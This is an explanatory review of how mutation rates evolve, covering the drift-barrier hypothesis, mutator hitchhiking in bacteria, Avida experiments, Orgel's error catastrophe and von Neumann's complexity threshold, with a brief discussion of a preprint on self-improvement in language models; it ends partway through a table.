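The advantage equals drift at U = 0.002 in the small population and at U = 0.000002 in the large one. Free recombination with s = 0.02 would raise both barriers 25-fold, to 0.05 and 0.00005. Smaller improvements would also raise both barriers, by a factor of five if each improvement cut the rate by 10% instead of half.

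Drift alone would let the mutation rate fall below the barrier as well as rise above it, so Lynch's hypothesis also includes an upward pressure from mutation bias. Far more mutations damage a repair gene than improve it, so mutators should arise more often than antimutators.

In the small population at U = 0.001, by the standard formula for drift and selection, a variant that halves the rate is 1.6 times as likely to take over as a neutral variant, and one that doubles the rate is 0.3 times as likely. If doubling variants arise ten times as often, a bias that Lynch uses for illustration, doublings take over about twice as often as halvings and the rate rises. At U = 0.002, selection is strong enough to reverse this, and three times as many halvings as doublings take over. The rate therefore settles near the barrier whether it starts above or below.

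Lafond and colleagues find the argument for a bias plausible but note little direct evidence for it. In Liu and Zhang's yeast, lines that clearly lost accuracy outnumbered those that clearly gained it by only about 1.5 to one, although each line's change may combine several mutations. With a bias that mild, the small population would settle at a rate several times lower.

The calculation is much less reliable as a prediction of actual rates. With an Ne of 400 million and improvements of 10%, it puts the barrier for asexual *E. coli* at U = 0.000000025. Liu and Zhang's estimate of the real U is about 33,000 times as high. The barrier would be higher if the available improvements were much smaller than 10%, or if bacteria exchanged genes often enough to weaken selection on mutators. Lynch accepts that the theory does not predict the absolute rate. It predicts that U should be inversely proportional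 to Ne.

### Other limits on the mutation rate

*Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* describes the error threshold as an upper limit on the mutation rate that exists even in an infinitely large population. The drift barrier is a lower limit that exists only because populations are finite, and it explains where the rate settles rather than where function collapses. The population of 1,000 settles at a U of about 0.002, whereas a sequence with a tenfold advantage reaches Eigen's threshold at a U of about 2.3.

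Chemistry also limits how well an enzyme can distinguish a correct base from an incorrect one. Some species have per-site mutation rates more than 1,000 times lower than others, so Lynch argues that most species, if not all, are less accurate than this limit allows. He leaves open whether species with the largest populations come close to the limit.

If greater fidelity directly reduced fitness, improvement would stop even without drift, at the mutation rate where further accuracy would do as much harm as good. Lafond and colleagues point out that this harm could also replace mutation bias as the upward pressure on mutation rates in Lynch's hypothesis. Species with larger populations would still have lower mutation rates, so researchers can't use that pattern to tell the two pressures apart.

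### Drake's rule and population size

In 1991 the geneticist John Drake noticed that microbes with very different genome sizes all had about 0.003 mutations per genome per generation. For a genome the size of *E. coli*'s, that is one error per 1.5 billion letters. Drake attributed the uniformity to "deep general forces", but his sample was small: three viruses that infect bacteria, *E. coli*, budding yeast and the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*.

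Lynch retested the rule on more species, using whole-genome sequencing. If the number of mutations per genome were constant, doubling the genome would halve the per-site rate, giving a slope of −1 on a logarithmic plot. Among microbes the slope was −0.61, with a standard error of 0.23, and genome size explained only 32% of the variation. The trend among bacteria depended entirely on one species. Among multicellular organisms, those with larger genomes had higher rates.

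The drift barrier could explain why the rule works roughly for microbes and fails elsewhere. Selection acts on the number of harmful mutations in the whole genome, so a species with more functional DNA needs a lower per-site rate to reach the same U. But U should depend on Ne, and large organisms tend to have small populations. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reports that the per-site rate falls with both Ne and the amount of protein-coding DNA. Some single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) have large populations and more genes than bacteria, which would explain why they copy their DNA more accurately than any known bacterium.

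Lynch's later analysis gives the slope of the mutation rate against Ne, again on a logarithmic plot.

| Organisms and rate | Slope | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, per site | −0.76 | 86% |
| Single-celled eukaryotes, per site | −0.70 | 69% |
| Multicellular eukaryotes, per site | −0.33 | 44% |
| All three groups, per protein-coding genome | −0.74 | 86% |

A slope of −0.74 means that a tenfold larger Ne corresponds to a mutation rate about 5.5 times lower, whereas the theory predicts a rate ten times lower. Lynch attributes part of the gap to functional DNA outside genes, which the analysis left out. In humans, the DNA under selection is about 5.8 times as large as the protein-coding part, while in bacteria the two are nearly equal. Including the omitted DNA would therefore raise U most in species with small populations, making the slope steeper.

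The way researchers estimate Ne could also create an inverse relation by itself. They usually divide a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate, so if they overestimate the rate, they underestimate Ne. Lynch replies that such errors are too small to matter. Seven estimates of the human rate, for example, differ by less than a factor of two. Insertions and deletions provide a better check, because their rate does not enter the estimate of Ne. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) reports an inverse relation for them too, in 14 species.

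The pattern is also evidence against the idea that selection tunes mutation rates for fast adaptation, at least as simulated in *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate*, where larger populations had higher optimum rates. It is weaker evidence against Liu and Zhang's version of Orr's optimum, which falls as populations grow.

### Vertebrates and generation time

The relation is much weaker among vertebrates. Bergeron, Besenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the germline mutation rate across vertebrates*, counted new mutations by comparing the genomes of parents and offspring in 151 families from 68 species. The rate per generation varied by a factor of 40. Species with larger populations tended to have lower rates, but Ne explained only 8% of the variation across all the vertebrates, while age at sexual maturity explained 18%. Among mammals alone, Ne explained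 31%.

Bergeron and colleagues warn that generation time could produce the whole correlation. Animals that reproduce late have more time to accumulate mutations before passing them on, and tend to have small populations. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Weinstein and Roy that compared several causal models. The data supported one in which generation time influences both the mutation rate and Ne, and Ne has no independent effect on the mutation rate.

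Vertebrate rates may also vary too little for a clear test. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) included only family-based estimates from at least five sets of parents and offspring. Nearly all of these rates across animals fell between one and ten mutations per billion letters per generation, although generation times differed a thousandfold. Bergeron and colleagues had about two families per species, so sampling error probably accounts for part of their 40-fold range. Ne also varies much less among mammals than between mammals and microbes, which would make any effect harder to detect.

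A recent extension of the hypothesis may explain why animal rates are so similar. In *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate*, Zhu, Beichman and Harris (2025) consider a "clocklike" mutator, which adds a fixed number of mutations to the reproductive cells each year of adult life. The later an animal reproduces, the more of these mutations its offspring inherit, so the mutator's disadvantage is proportional to generation time. Whether selection can remove the mutator therefore depends on generation time multiplied by Ne.

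In the data Zhu and colleagues used, Ne is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of generation time. If one species' generation time is 100 times another's, its Ne is about one-ninth as large, but selection against a clocklike mutator is still about 11 times stronger relative to drift. Long-lived species should therefore have lower mutation rates per year in their reproductive cells, despite their small populations.

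Zhu and colleagues tested this on eight mammals by separating the mutations that accumulate before puberty from those added each year afterward. The yearly rate after puberty was lower in species with longer generations, and was nearly five times as high in mice as in humans. The number of mutations before puberty showed no significant trend. De Manuel and colleagues explain that stronger drift and stronger selection could roughly cancel in long-lived animals, leaving the rate per generation almost constant. This requires species to have similar amounts of functional DNA, which is plausible because the protein-coding part varies only about twofold among animals.

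The evidence covers only eight species, and one of them, a lemur called the aye-aye, was an outlier. Faster metabolism or greater sperm production could also explain the higher yearly mutation rates in short-lived animals. The extension also makes the drift barrier harder to refute with vertebrate data, because a weak correlation between Ne and the mutation rate per generation no longer counts against it.

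### Species that depart from the pattern

Ciliates, single-celled organisms that swim with tiny hairs, have the lowest known mutation rates. *Tetrahymena thermophila* makes about one error per 130 billion letters. Ciliates have large populations, but Lafond and colleagues note that their mutation rates are unusually low even for their Ne. Ciliates can also reproduce sexually, whereas the simple theory predicts the lowest rates in asexual species.

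Occasional sex may explain this. In Lafond and colleagues' simulations, an antimutator spread just as readily in populations that reproduced sexually only once in 100 generations as in fully asexual ones. In the asexual populations, it ended up on only one of each individual's two copies of the chromosome. Occasional sex put it on both, which lowered the mutation rate further.

*Low Base-Substitution Mutation Rate but High Rate of Slippage Mutations* reports that the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* has a mutation rate similar to those of two ciliates, although its population and genome sizes appear to differ from theirs. *Neurospora crassa*, one of the six organisms behind Drake's rule, is at the other extreme. According to *Repeat-induced point mutation in Neurospora crassa causes the highest known mutation rate*, it has the highest known rate of any cellular organism because of a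 process that mutates repeated DNA. Its rate per ordinary cell division is much lower, about six errors per ten billion letters, so whether it is an exception depends on which rate is used.

Even species that fit the drift-barrier hypothesis can be ambiguous evidence for it. The Atlantic herring has an enormous population and a low mutation rate of two errors per billion DNA letters per generation. But *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* cautions that the population has fluctuated and that living in cold water may itself reduce mutation.

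### Bacteria without mismatch repair

An experiment can vary population size within a single species. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022) let *E. coli* evolve for 1,000 days. They started with a normal strain and one without mismatch repair, a system that corrects wrong letters in newly copied DNA. Losing this system raised the single-letter mutation rate 69-fold. Each day, they transferred a tenth, a ten-thousandth or a ten-millionth of a culture to fresh medium, which gave three very different effective population sizes.

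They then measured the evolved cells' mutation rates by passing about 25 lines per cell through single-cell bottlenecks, as in Liu and Zhang's yeast experiment. The table shows the changes in mutation rate from each strain's ancestor.

| Ne | Single-letter rate, no mismatch repair | Short insertions and deletions, no mismatch repair | Single-letter rate, normal strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | No significant change | Significant fall | No significant change |
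| 7.5 million | −17% | −23% | +30% |
| 1,300 | −42% | −48% | +50% |

The high mutation rates fell and the low ones rose, as expected if both strains were moving toward a barrier. But the largest falls came in the smallest populations, where selection is weakest. Those populations had more time to change. They went through about 23,000 generations, compared with 3,300 in the largest ones, because a smaller transfer leaves more room to grow each day.

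They were also still far above their drift barrier. Without mismatch repair, each genome gained about 0.13 mutations per generation. Even if only a tenth of those were harmful, cutting the mutation rate by 40% would give an advantage of 0.5%, about seven times the strength of drift at an Ne of 1,300.

Drift can explain the normal strain's rise in mutation rate in the smallest populations, but not in the middle ones. The normal strain gained about 0.002 mutations per genome, so a 50% increase lowers fitness by at most 0.1%, which is close to the strength of drift at an Ne of 1,300. At an Ne of 7.5 million, even a 30% increase should lower fitness by hundreds of times more than drift could hide. Wei and colleagues suggest that mutators may have spread in the middle populations along with beneficial mutations they had caused. The rise may also be partly noise, since the statistical support was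 modest (P = 0.03) and only two populations per treatment were fully measured.

Another treatment was a clearer exception. When normal bacteria received fresh medium only every ten days, their average single-letter mutation rate rose 121-fold, and the likely mutators first appeared after only 59 to 99 generations. Wei and colleagues concede that the drift barrier can't fully explain this, and again credit beneficial mutations.

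They also reject Liu and Zhang's claim that yeast refutes the hypothesis, arguing that deleting the repair gene gave the yeast lines an unnatural mix of mutations and that the drift barrier allows mutation rates to wander over time. The unnatural mix could have exaggerated how fast mutation rates change without selection, but the wandering doesn't explain why the rates of natural strains vary so little.

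### Layers of error correction

Cells correct errors in layers. Suppose the copying enzyme adds one wrong letter in 100,000. Proofreading, which removes a wrong letter soon after the enzyme adds it, misses one error in 100, and mismatch repair misses one in 100 of those that remain. The final error rate is then one in a billion. Selection acts on this final rate, regardless of which layer is responsible for it.

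A later layer handles only the errors that earlier ones missed, so a small rise in its error rate does less harm. Raising the copying enzyme's error rate by one in a million raises the total error rate by 10%, while the same rise in the share of errors that mismatch repair misses raises the total by only 0.01%. Drift can therefore leave the later layers much less accurate, and Lynch reports that proofreading and mismatch repair have much higher error rates than the copying step.

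Lynch applies the same reasoning to the error-prone enzymes that many cells use to copy damaged DNA under stress. He argues that these enzymes copy so little DNA that selection hardly acts on their accuracy. This is a simpler explanation than that of some biologists, who think selection made the enzymes inaccurate because their errors can be useful mutations.

The drift barrier can be tested within a species by comparing yeast cells with one and two sets of chromosomes. Budding yeast usually has two sets and fission yeast usually has one, but both can live with either. Lafond and colleagues cite experiments in which each species copied its DNA more accurately in its usual state, where selection has had more opportunity to improve copying and repair.

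Suppose the total error rate of one in a billion is already at the drift barrier, and a new layer evolves that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors. The total falls to one in ten billion. Mutations that slightly weaken the older layers now do too little harm for selection to remove them, so they accumulate until the total is back near one in a billion. The lineage has four layers instead of three and is no more accurate than before. It also now depends on the new layer, because losing it would raise the error rate tenfold.

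Wei and colleagues' experiment ran this process in reverse. Their bacteria had lost the mismatch-repair gene and could not restore it by mutation, yet in the smallest populations their single-letter error rate still fell by 42%. The rest of the cell's machinery evidently had room to improve, and did so under selection once errors became common. Wei and colleagues take this as support for the layered account, though they do not establish which mechanisms improved.

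## Systems that change their own mutation rate and error correction

A lineage free to change its own mutation rate may not find a good one, although Wei and colleagues' results with bacteria might suggest that it will. Selection can act on a mutation rate only through mutations that have already happened. A beneficial mutation helps its carrier immediately, while the harm from a high rate builds up over many generations.

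### How a mutator spreads

In an asexual population, a mutator's disadvantage starts at zero and eventually reaches ΔU, the number of extra harmful mutations it causes per genome per generation. If each of these mutations reduces fitness by a fraction s, the disadvantage after t generations is about

ΔU × (1 − e^(−st))

*Consequences of mutator hitchhiking in asexual populations* (Sniegowski, 2017) estimates that normal *E. coli* gets 0.0002 harmful mutations per genome per generation, and that a mutator with 100 times the normal mutation rate gets 0.02. If each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the mutator is only 0.2% less fit than its neighbours after ten generations, 1.3% after 100, and almost 2% after 300. A beneficial mutation that raises fitness by 5% outweighs even the full 2% loss. If a mutator cell gets that mutation first, its descendants take over and the high mutation rate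 spreads with them, which biologists call hitchhiking.

Mutators are rare, but they produce more than their share of beneficial mutations. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* cites an estimate that about one *E. coli* cell in a million turns into a mutator each generation. If mutators had a 2% disadvantage, they would make up about one cell in 20,000. Since each mutates 100 times as often as a normal cell, they would produce about one beneficial mutation in 200. After about 140 beneficial mutations had spread through the whole population, there would be an even chance that at least one had carried the mutator trait with it.

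Antimutators rarely spread by hitchhiking. *Mutation Rate Evolution*, an undated account by one of the researchers who studied hitchhiking, gives two reasons. Breaking a repair gene is easier than improving one, and an antimutator's advantage comes slowly. When an antimutator first appears, its genome has as many harmful mutations as others in the population, and it gains an advantage only as its descendants avoid new ones.

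### Mutators in Lenski's populations

Lenski's *E. coli* have lived in the same medium since 1988. In 1997, Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported that the mutation rate had risen roughly 100-fold in three of the 12 populations. Theory had predicted that in a constant environment the rate should fall as far as physiology allows.

In *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) used published DNA sequences from samples spanning 60,000 generations to trace the faults in all six populations that became mutators. The table lists the main mutator mutation in each. The genes *mutS* and *mutL* are part of the mismatch repair system, and *mutT* protects DNA from oxidative damage.

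| Population | Faulty gene | Generation when the mutation appeared | Later rate of new single-letter mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ara−2 | *mutL* | 2,250 | Fell to about the original level |
| Ara+3 | *mutS* | 2,750 | Fell |
| Ara+6 | *mutT* | 4,750 | Fell |
| Ara−4 | *mutL* | 7,250 | No clear fall |
| Ara−1 | *mutT* | 26,250 | Fell slightly |
| Ara−3 | *mutS* | 34,750 | No clear fall |

The recovery in Ara−2 depended on an unusual kind of mutation in the *mutL* gene. The gene normally has three copies of a six-letter sequence in a row, and the mutator had a fourth. Copying enzymes often slip on such repeats, so the extra copy was easy to lose. Even so, the repaired version did not take over until generation 42,250, about 40,000 generations after the fault appeared.

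Ara−1 never repaired its *mutT* gene. Wielgoss and colleagues reported in 2013 that mutations in a second gene, *mutY*, partly compensated for the fault. These mutations also appear to be defects, because Maddamsetti and Grant found a late increase in the kind of error that a faulty *mutY* causes. The total error rate fell even though the cell now had two faulty repair genes. Compensation also seems to explain why mutation rates fell in the ethanol experiment once the concentration stopped rising, since *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that none of the original repair faults had reverted.

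Mutators can also persist alongside normal cells without taking over. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, followed *E. coli* in mice and found lineages with up to 1,000 times the normal mutation rate. The mutators coexisted with more accurate lineages for over 1,000 generations, and some accumulated more than 600 mutations. Ramiro and colleagues estimate that the typical harmful mutation reduced fitness by no more than 0.01% per generation. At that rate, a mutator's disadvantage takes about 10,000 generations to build up, so it would matter little over 1,000 generations.

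### Can the mutation rate run away?

After one mutator spreads by hitchhiking, a second can do the same, raising the mutation rate further. In 2007 Gerrish, Sniegowski and two colleagues argued that repeated hitchhiking could drive an asexual population to extinction. Sniegowski and Gerrish (2008), in *Evolution of the genomic mutation rate*, describe their simulations, which by default had 10,000 individuals and an average of 0.1 mutations per genome. Of every 10,000 mutations, on average 1,000 were harmful, 3 were beneficial, 10 raised the mutation rate and 1 lowered it. Fitness rose at first as beneficial mutations spread, bringing mutators with them. It then fell, while the mutation rate kept climbing.

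In their analysis, the average mutation rate μ changes each generation by

cov(fitness, μ) + f·m·μ²

The first term, a covariance, represents hitchhiking and is positive when fitter individuals also mutate more. In the second term, f is the share of mutations that raise the rate and m is the proportion by which each one raises it. The rate is squared because a high rate produces mutators more often, and each one multiplies a rate that is already high. With the simulation's values and no selection, the rate would take about 170,000 generations to double from 0.1 and about 17,000 to double from 1.

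*Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (Gerrish, Colato and Sniegowski, 2012) defines two ways adaptation can fail as the mutation rate rises. Average fitness can decline even though beneficial mutations are still available, or beneficial mutations can become rarer because their carriers acquire too many new harmful ones. The simplest condition for extinction comes from Bull and colleagues' theory, in which a bacterium that divides in two leaves an average of 2e^(−U) successful offspring. That average is less than one if U is above 0.69. Normal *E. coli* has a U about 3,500 times lower than this threshold, but Sniegowski estimates a U of 0.9 for a strain with two faulty genes that together raise its mutation rate 4,500-fold.

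Sniegowski and Gerrish tested whether such a double mutator would die out. They grew six populations of it and six of a single mutator, diluting each a millionfold every day. All six double-mutator populations went extinct between days 93 and 98, after roughly 1,800 generations, while all six single-mutator populations survived. Early measurements suggested that the double mutators' fitness rose sharply and then collapsed. These results come from preliminary conference slides, and it is odd that six separate populations died within five days of one another. A steady, predictable accumulation of faults could explain this, but so could a bad batch of medium that killed only weakened cells.

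The highest-rate strain in Sprouffske and colleagues' experiment came from the same double mutator, and none of its eight populations died out in 3,000 generations. By then their mutation rates had fallen to an average of 18% of the ancestor's, judging by one cell line from each population. But the strain's measured initial rate was only 139 times the normal strain's, instead of the expected 4,500 times. Sprouffske and colleagues suspect it may have acquired an antimutator mutation while moving between laboratories. If so, the experiment started well below the point where extinction was likely.

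Other experiments tested whether a second mutator spreads. Sniegowski reports that when single mutators faced three antibiotics in succession, all nine survivors examined had acquired a second mutator mutation, as had the one survivor examined from a repeat. The nine came from the same plate, so they could all be descendants of one cell. But in a low-glucose medium, a double mutator that started at about 3% of the population disappeared within 70 generations in all ten trials.

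The disadvantage formula explains this difference. With U at 0.9 and s at 1%, a double mutator is already about 9% less fit than normal cells after ten generations, so the delay that protects a 100-fold mutator gives little protection to a much stronger one. Antibiotics offset this loss of fitness by giving resistant cells an enormous immediate advantage.

Without such extreme selection, mutation rates can rise or fall. Sniegowski's group grew 30 populations of a single mutator for about 900 generations, then measured the mutation rates of 150 cell lines. Rates were clearly higher than the ancestor's in 14 lines, clearly lower in 34, and about the same in 102. In one population, all five lines had higher rates, as expected from repeated hitchhiking. But under the ratchet theory decreases should also be rare, and they were more than twice as common as increases.

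The runaway also depends on conditions that many populations don't meet. A mutator must stay linked to the mutations it causes. *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species* simulated adaptation to a changing climate and found that high rates evolved only with complete linkage, or if half of all mutations were beneficial. *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate* cites earlier theory in which small populations always keep their rates low. In Gerrish and Sniegowski's simulations, a fixed share of mutations was beneficial however well adapted the population was. Real populations in a constant environment run short of beneficial mutations, so mutators have fewer to hitchhike on.

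Surveys of natural bacteria suggest that mutators often arise but rarely take over. Sniegowski and Gerrish cite studies that found them in about 3% of samples of disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, and in 20% of *Pseudomonas* samples from people with cystic fibrosis. Runaway mutation is therefore a plausible danger for asexual lineages under repeated strong selection, but the experiments do not show that it usually happens.

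### Rates that evolve too low

A lineage can also reduce its mutation rate too far. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* tested this in Avida, software in which self-copying programs mutate and compete for space and processing time. Each program had 100 instructions, and performing any of 77 logic functions doubled its speed. Clune and colleagues first ran populations of 3,600 programs at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per genome.

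They then let each program's mutation rate change slightly when it reproduced. The rate ended far below the best fixed value of 4.6 whether it started above or below it, and populations that started above 4.6 passed through it on the way down. At the best fixed rate, typical final fitness was equivalent to about 48 doublings of the ancestor's. With evolving rates, it was equivalent to 15 doublings in populations that started high and four in those that started low.

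The researchers showed why by putting programs with the best long-term rate in direct competition with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. In all 50 trials, the programs that never mutated drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations. The best long-term rate was 4.6 mutations per genome. Fewer than 1% of copies are perfect at that rate, so the programs that used it had a heavy mutational load from the start, while their advantage in adaptation appeared only later. In the experiments with fixed rates, the lowest rate was best before generation 50, and 4.6 became the best at around generation 230.

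Clune and colleagues suspected that rugged landscapes caused the problem, because a population on a local peak may have to wait a long time for its next improvement. To test this, they built a much simpler landscape with valleys of different widths between its peaks. Mutation rates evolved close to the optimum when there was no valley or a narrow one. With wider valleys, the optimal rate rose, but the evolved rate fell to orders of magnitude below it.

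In one set of trials on a landscape with a wide valley, a type with a quarter of the best mutation rate took over in 24 of 250 runs. When the researchers placed a single member of the best-rate type across the valley at the start, so that it didn't have to wait for an improvement, the low-rate type never took over.

This process reinforces itself, as Gerrish and Sniegowski's does, but it pushes mutation rates down instead of up. A lower rate lengthens the wait for the next improvement, which gives even more accurate copiers time to take over. Clune and colleagues conclude that the upward runaway shouldn't occur on rugged landscapes, but this is probably an overstatement. They tested a bias toward higher rates, but only up to the point where increases were 1.6 times as likely as decreases, compared with ten times in the runaway simulations. They also kept the programs' ability to copy separate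 from their mutation rates, so nothing in Avida corresponded to a repair gene that is easy to break and hard to fix.

Clune and colleagues suggest that engineers who use artificial evolution on complex problems will often get better results from a high fixed mutation rate than from one that evolves. The engineers still have to find that fixed rate, which differs from one problem to another.

### Environments that keep the rate up

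A changing environment can stop the decline. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) also used Avida, with up to 22,500 programs. Each of two environments rewarded one set of tasks and penalised the set that the other rewarded. Depending on the run, the environment switched about every three, 30 or 300 generations, changed at random, or stayed constant.

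The researchers first fixed the mutation rate at 0.001 per instruction, or about one mutation for every ten offspring. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program from each population and tested every version that differed from it by one or two instructions, about 3.1 million versions per program. They counted how many were perfectly adapted to the other environment. The median was about 45,800 if the environment had switched every 30 generations, 4,600 if it had switched every 300, and one if it had stayed constant. Lineages under the 30-generation cycle had evolved programs that a small mutation could adapt to the other environment.

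Kumawat and colleagues then let the mutation rate evolve, starting at 0.001. In a constant environment it fell to a median of 0.000007, but when the environment switched every 30 generations it ended at 0.0009. When these programs entered an environment with many new tasks, those from the 30-generation cycle learned a median of 42, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 18 for programs from the fastest cycle. Programs that had evolved at a fixed rate showed the same differences when given the evolved mutation rates. A high mutation rate therefore helped programs solve new problems, while familiar problems were easier for programs with useful mutants nearby.

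The researchers conclude that, despite the earlier failures, evolution can optimise mutation rates in complex, changing environments. In their results, the environment clearly prevented the rate from collapsing, but it may not have led the rate to an optimum. In the 30-generation cycle, populations that started at a rate of 0.001 ended at 0.0009, and those that started at 0.0001 ended at 0.0002. If selection were moving all of them towards one best rate, they should have ended closer together. The rate they approached, about 0.0018, was also the one that gave the most useful nearby mutants, which isn't necessarily the rate of fastest long-term adaptation.

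The result also depends on a predictable cycle and a severe conflict between the two environments. Kumawat and colleagues designed the penalties to prevent programs from succeeding in both. In nature, an organism might evolve a general solution or sense its surroundings and adjust, without needing new mutations each time the environment changes.

### Orgel's feedback: faulty machinery that makes faulty machinery

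A cell uses proteins to make its proteins. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that if some of these proteins are faulty, they will make more mistakes when they build their own replacements, and those replacements may be worse still. He suggested that such an "error catastrophe" might explain ageing.

Let e be the share of errors in one round of protein-making. Some errors, a, occur even if the machinery is perfect, and faulty machinery adds a further b times the previous round's errors. The next round's share is then

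e′ = a + b·e

If b is below 1, the error rate settles at a/(1 − b). With a at one in 10,000, it settles at two in 10,000 when b is 0.5 and at ten in 10,000 when b is 0.9. The error rate keeps growing if b is above 1, and with the same a and b at 1.1, it rises from zero to almost 12% after 50 rounds. Orgel at first expected errors to keep growing, but in 1970 he published a correction acknowledging that they could also level off.

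The value of b is probably below 1, because many faulty proteins do not work at all and so cannot build others badly, and because cells break down damaged ones. Cells also build each new protein from instructions in the DNA, which errors in protein-making usually leave intact. A faulty protein therefore lasts only until the cell replaces it, whereas a mutator passes its faulty repair gene to every descendant.

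A system that converges under normal conditions can correct small errors indefinitely and still fail after a large shock. Suppose errors interact, so that two faults together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Adding 100e² to the equation, with a = 0.0001 and b = 0.5, gives a stable error level of about 0.02% and a tipping point of about 0.48%, though these numbers are only illustrative. If a disturbance raises errors to 0.4%, they fall back to the stable level, but if it raises them to 0.6%, they grow without limit.

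Experiments did not find the runaway increase in errors that Orgel had suggested as a cause of ageing. In 1977 Edelmann and Gallant used the antibiotic streptomycin to make bacteria misread their genetic instructions, and errors rose to a new level and stayed there. In 1980 Harley and colleagues found that human cells growing in culture did not make more errors in their proteins as they aged. Old cells do contain altered proteins, but many of the changes happen after the cell has built them. This evidence counts against errors in protein-making as a general cause of ageing, but it doesn't rule out runaway errors in a less robust system.

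### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

Orgel's feedback concerns machinery that rebuilds itself. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what it would take for a machine to build another as complex as itself. An ordinary machine tool makes parts simpler than itself, but living things have produced descendants more complex than their ancestors. Von Neumann proposed a "minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative". Below that number, a machine can build only simpler machines. Above it, a suitably arranged machine could build others as complex as itself or even more complex.

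His solution combined a machine that can build whatever a description specifies with a tape that describes the machine. The machine follows the tape to build a new machine, then copies the tape and gives the copy to the offspring. If a mutation changes the description, the offspring inherits the changed design and builds from it. Cells work similarly, with DNA as the tape.

Von Neumann's threshold is a minimum complexity, while Eigen's is a maximum length for a given error rate. A lineage that gains complexity has to satisfy both, and Eigen's paradox shows how hard that can be. Unlike Eigen, von Neumann never derived his threshold from a formula. He used "complication" to mean roughly a machine's potential to do things, and he admitted that he had no adequate name for it.

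Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) hypothesize in a July preprint, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that a similar threshold may apply to language models. Nobody can yet measure a model's complexity on a single scale, so they define the threshold as the ability to form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever part of itself the system is improving. They call this ability introspection and argue that fully autonomous self-improvement requires it. Below the threshold, improvement may stay partial, depend on outside help or deteriorate.

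Zhang and colleagues' formal argument uses Kleene's second recursion theorem. The theorem guarantees that, for any computable procedure that takes a program as input, some program does exactly what the procedure would do with that program's own text. Self-inspecting programs are therefore possible in principle, though they acknowledge this doesn't show that any current language model contains one. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement, so even a complete self-description would not remove the need for testing.

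Zhang and colleagues cite two failures as evidence that current models are below the threshold. Some systems stop improving after a few rounds of revising their own answers, and some models' reasoning can get worse when they revise it without outside feedback. But unreliable evaluation could cause both failures even in a system with a perfect description of itself. Zhang and colleagues also treat model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on earlier models' output, as a separate problem that could affect a system with complete self-knowledge.

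Biology poses another difficulty for the analogy, because bacteria carry a complete description of themselves and have improved for billions of years without being able to examine it. Von Neumann's machine also follows and copies its tape without having to understand it. Introspection may be necessary for a system that must choose its own improvements without trial and error, but a lineage whose environment tests many variants can improve without it.

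## Error thresholds in evolving programs and search algorithms

Self-copying programs inherit information and make copying errors, as bacteria do, but researchers can set their error rate exactly and start any number of lineages from the same ancestor. Researchers can therefore test Eigen's threshold more directly with these programs than with any virus. For search algorithms that work by mutation and selection, mathematicians can also prove at what mutation rate the search fails.

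### Survival of the flattest

In 2001 Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and three colleagues used Avida to test whether the fastest copier always wins. They started two otherwise identical populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, with one mutating four times as often as the other. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, who re-ran part of the experiment in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005), give the rates as 0.5 and 2 mutations per genome.

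After 1,000 generations, the populations with the lower mutation rate tended to have faster copiers. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reports that the team chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. In all 12, the program from the low-rate population copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two it was more than ten times as fast. The programs in each pair then competed in one population at various mutation rates. In every pair, the faster copier won at low rates and the slower one drove it extinct at high rates.

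The researchers called this result "survival of the flattest" because the slower programs occupied lower but flatter peaks in the fitness landscape, where a typical mutation did less damage. According to Caltech, where several of them worked, the researchers expected asexual bacteria to behave similarly. It is less clear how the programs became robust. They did not need extra length, and Wilke and Adami suggest that the programs recoded their information in a more fault-tolerant form, with some redundancy and fewer highly optimised functions.

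When Comas and colleagues repeated the competitions, the slower programs still won at high enough mutation rates. The critical rate, at which the winner changed, was less stable. Avida gives each program a small random delay at the start, and the original team had used one set of delays for all of a pair's competitions. With new delays for each competition, the average critical rate in populations of 3,600 rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome. One pair's critical rate fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern.

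Comas and colleagues argue that the effect is therefore unlikely in RNA viruses, which usually have about one mutation per genome or fewer. They treat one mutation per genome as the error threshold, so a critical rate of two would exceed it. But Eigen's threshold depends on the best type's advantage, and with a tenfold advantage it is 2.3 errors per copy. The slower programs also kept copying themselves successfully above the critical rates, so their own threshold must have been higher. Their comparison is still a good reason not to apply Avida's numbers to viruses.

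### Why the flatter peak wins

Suppose each copy of a program has m mutations on average, and a fraction a of mutations are lethal while the rest have no effect. A fraction e^(−am) of the copies then survive, so the program's growth rate is its copying speed multiplied by e^(−am). The table compares a fast program, for which 90% of mutations are lethal, with a robust one, for which 60% are lethal. The fast program copies itself 1.5 times as quickly as the robust one.

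| Mutations per copy (m) | Growth of the fast program | Growth of the robust program |
|---|---|---|
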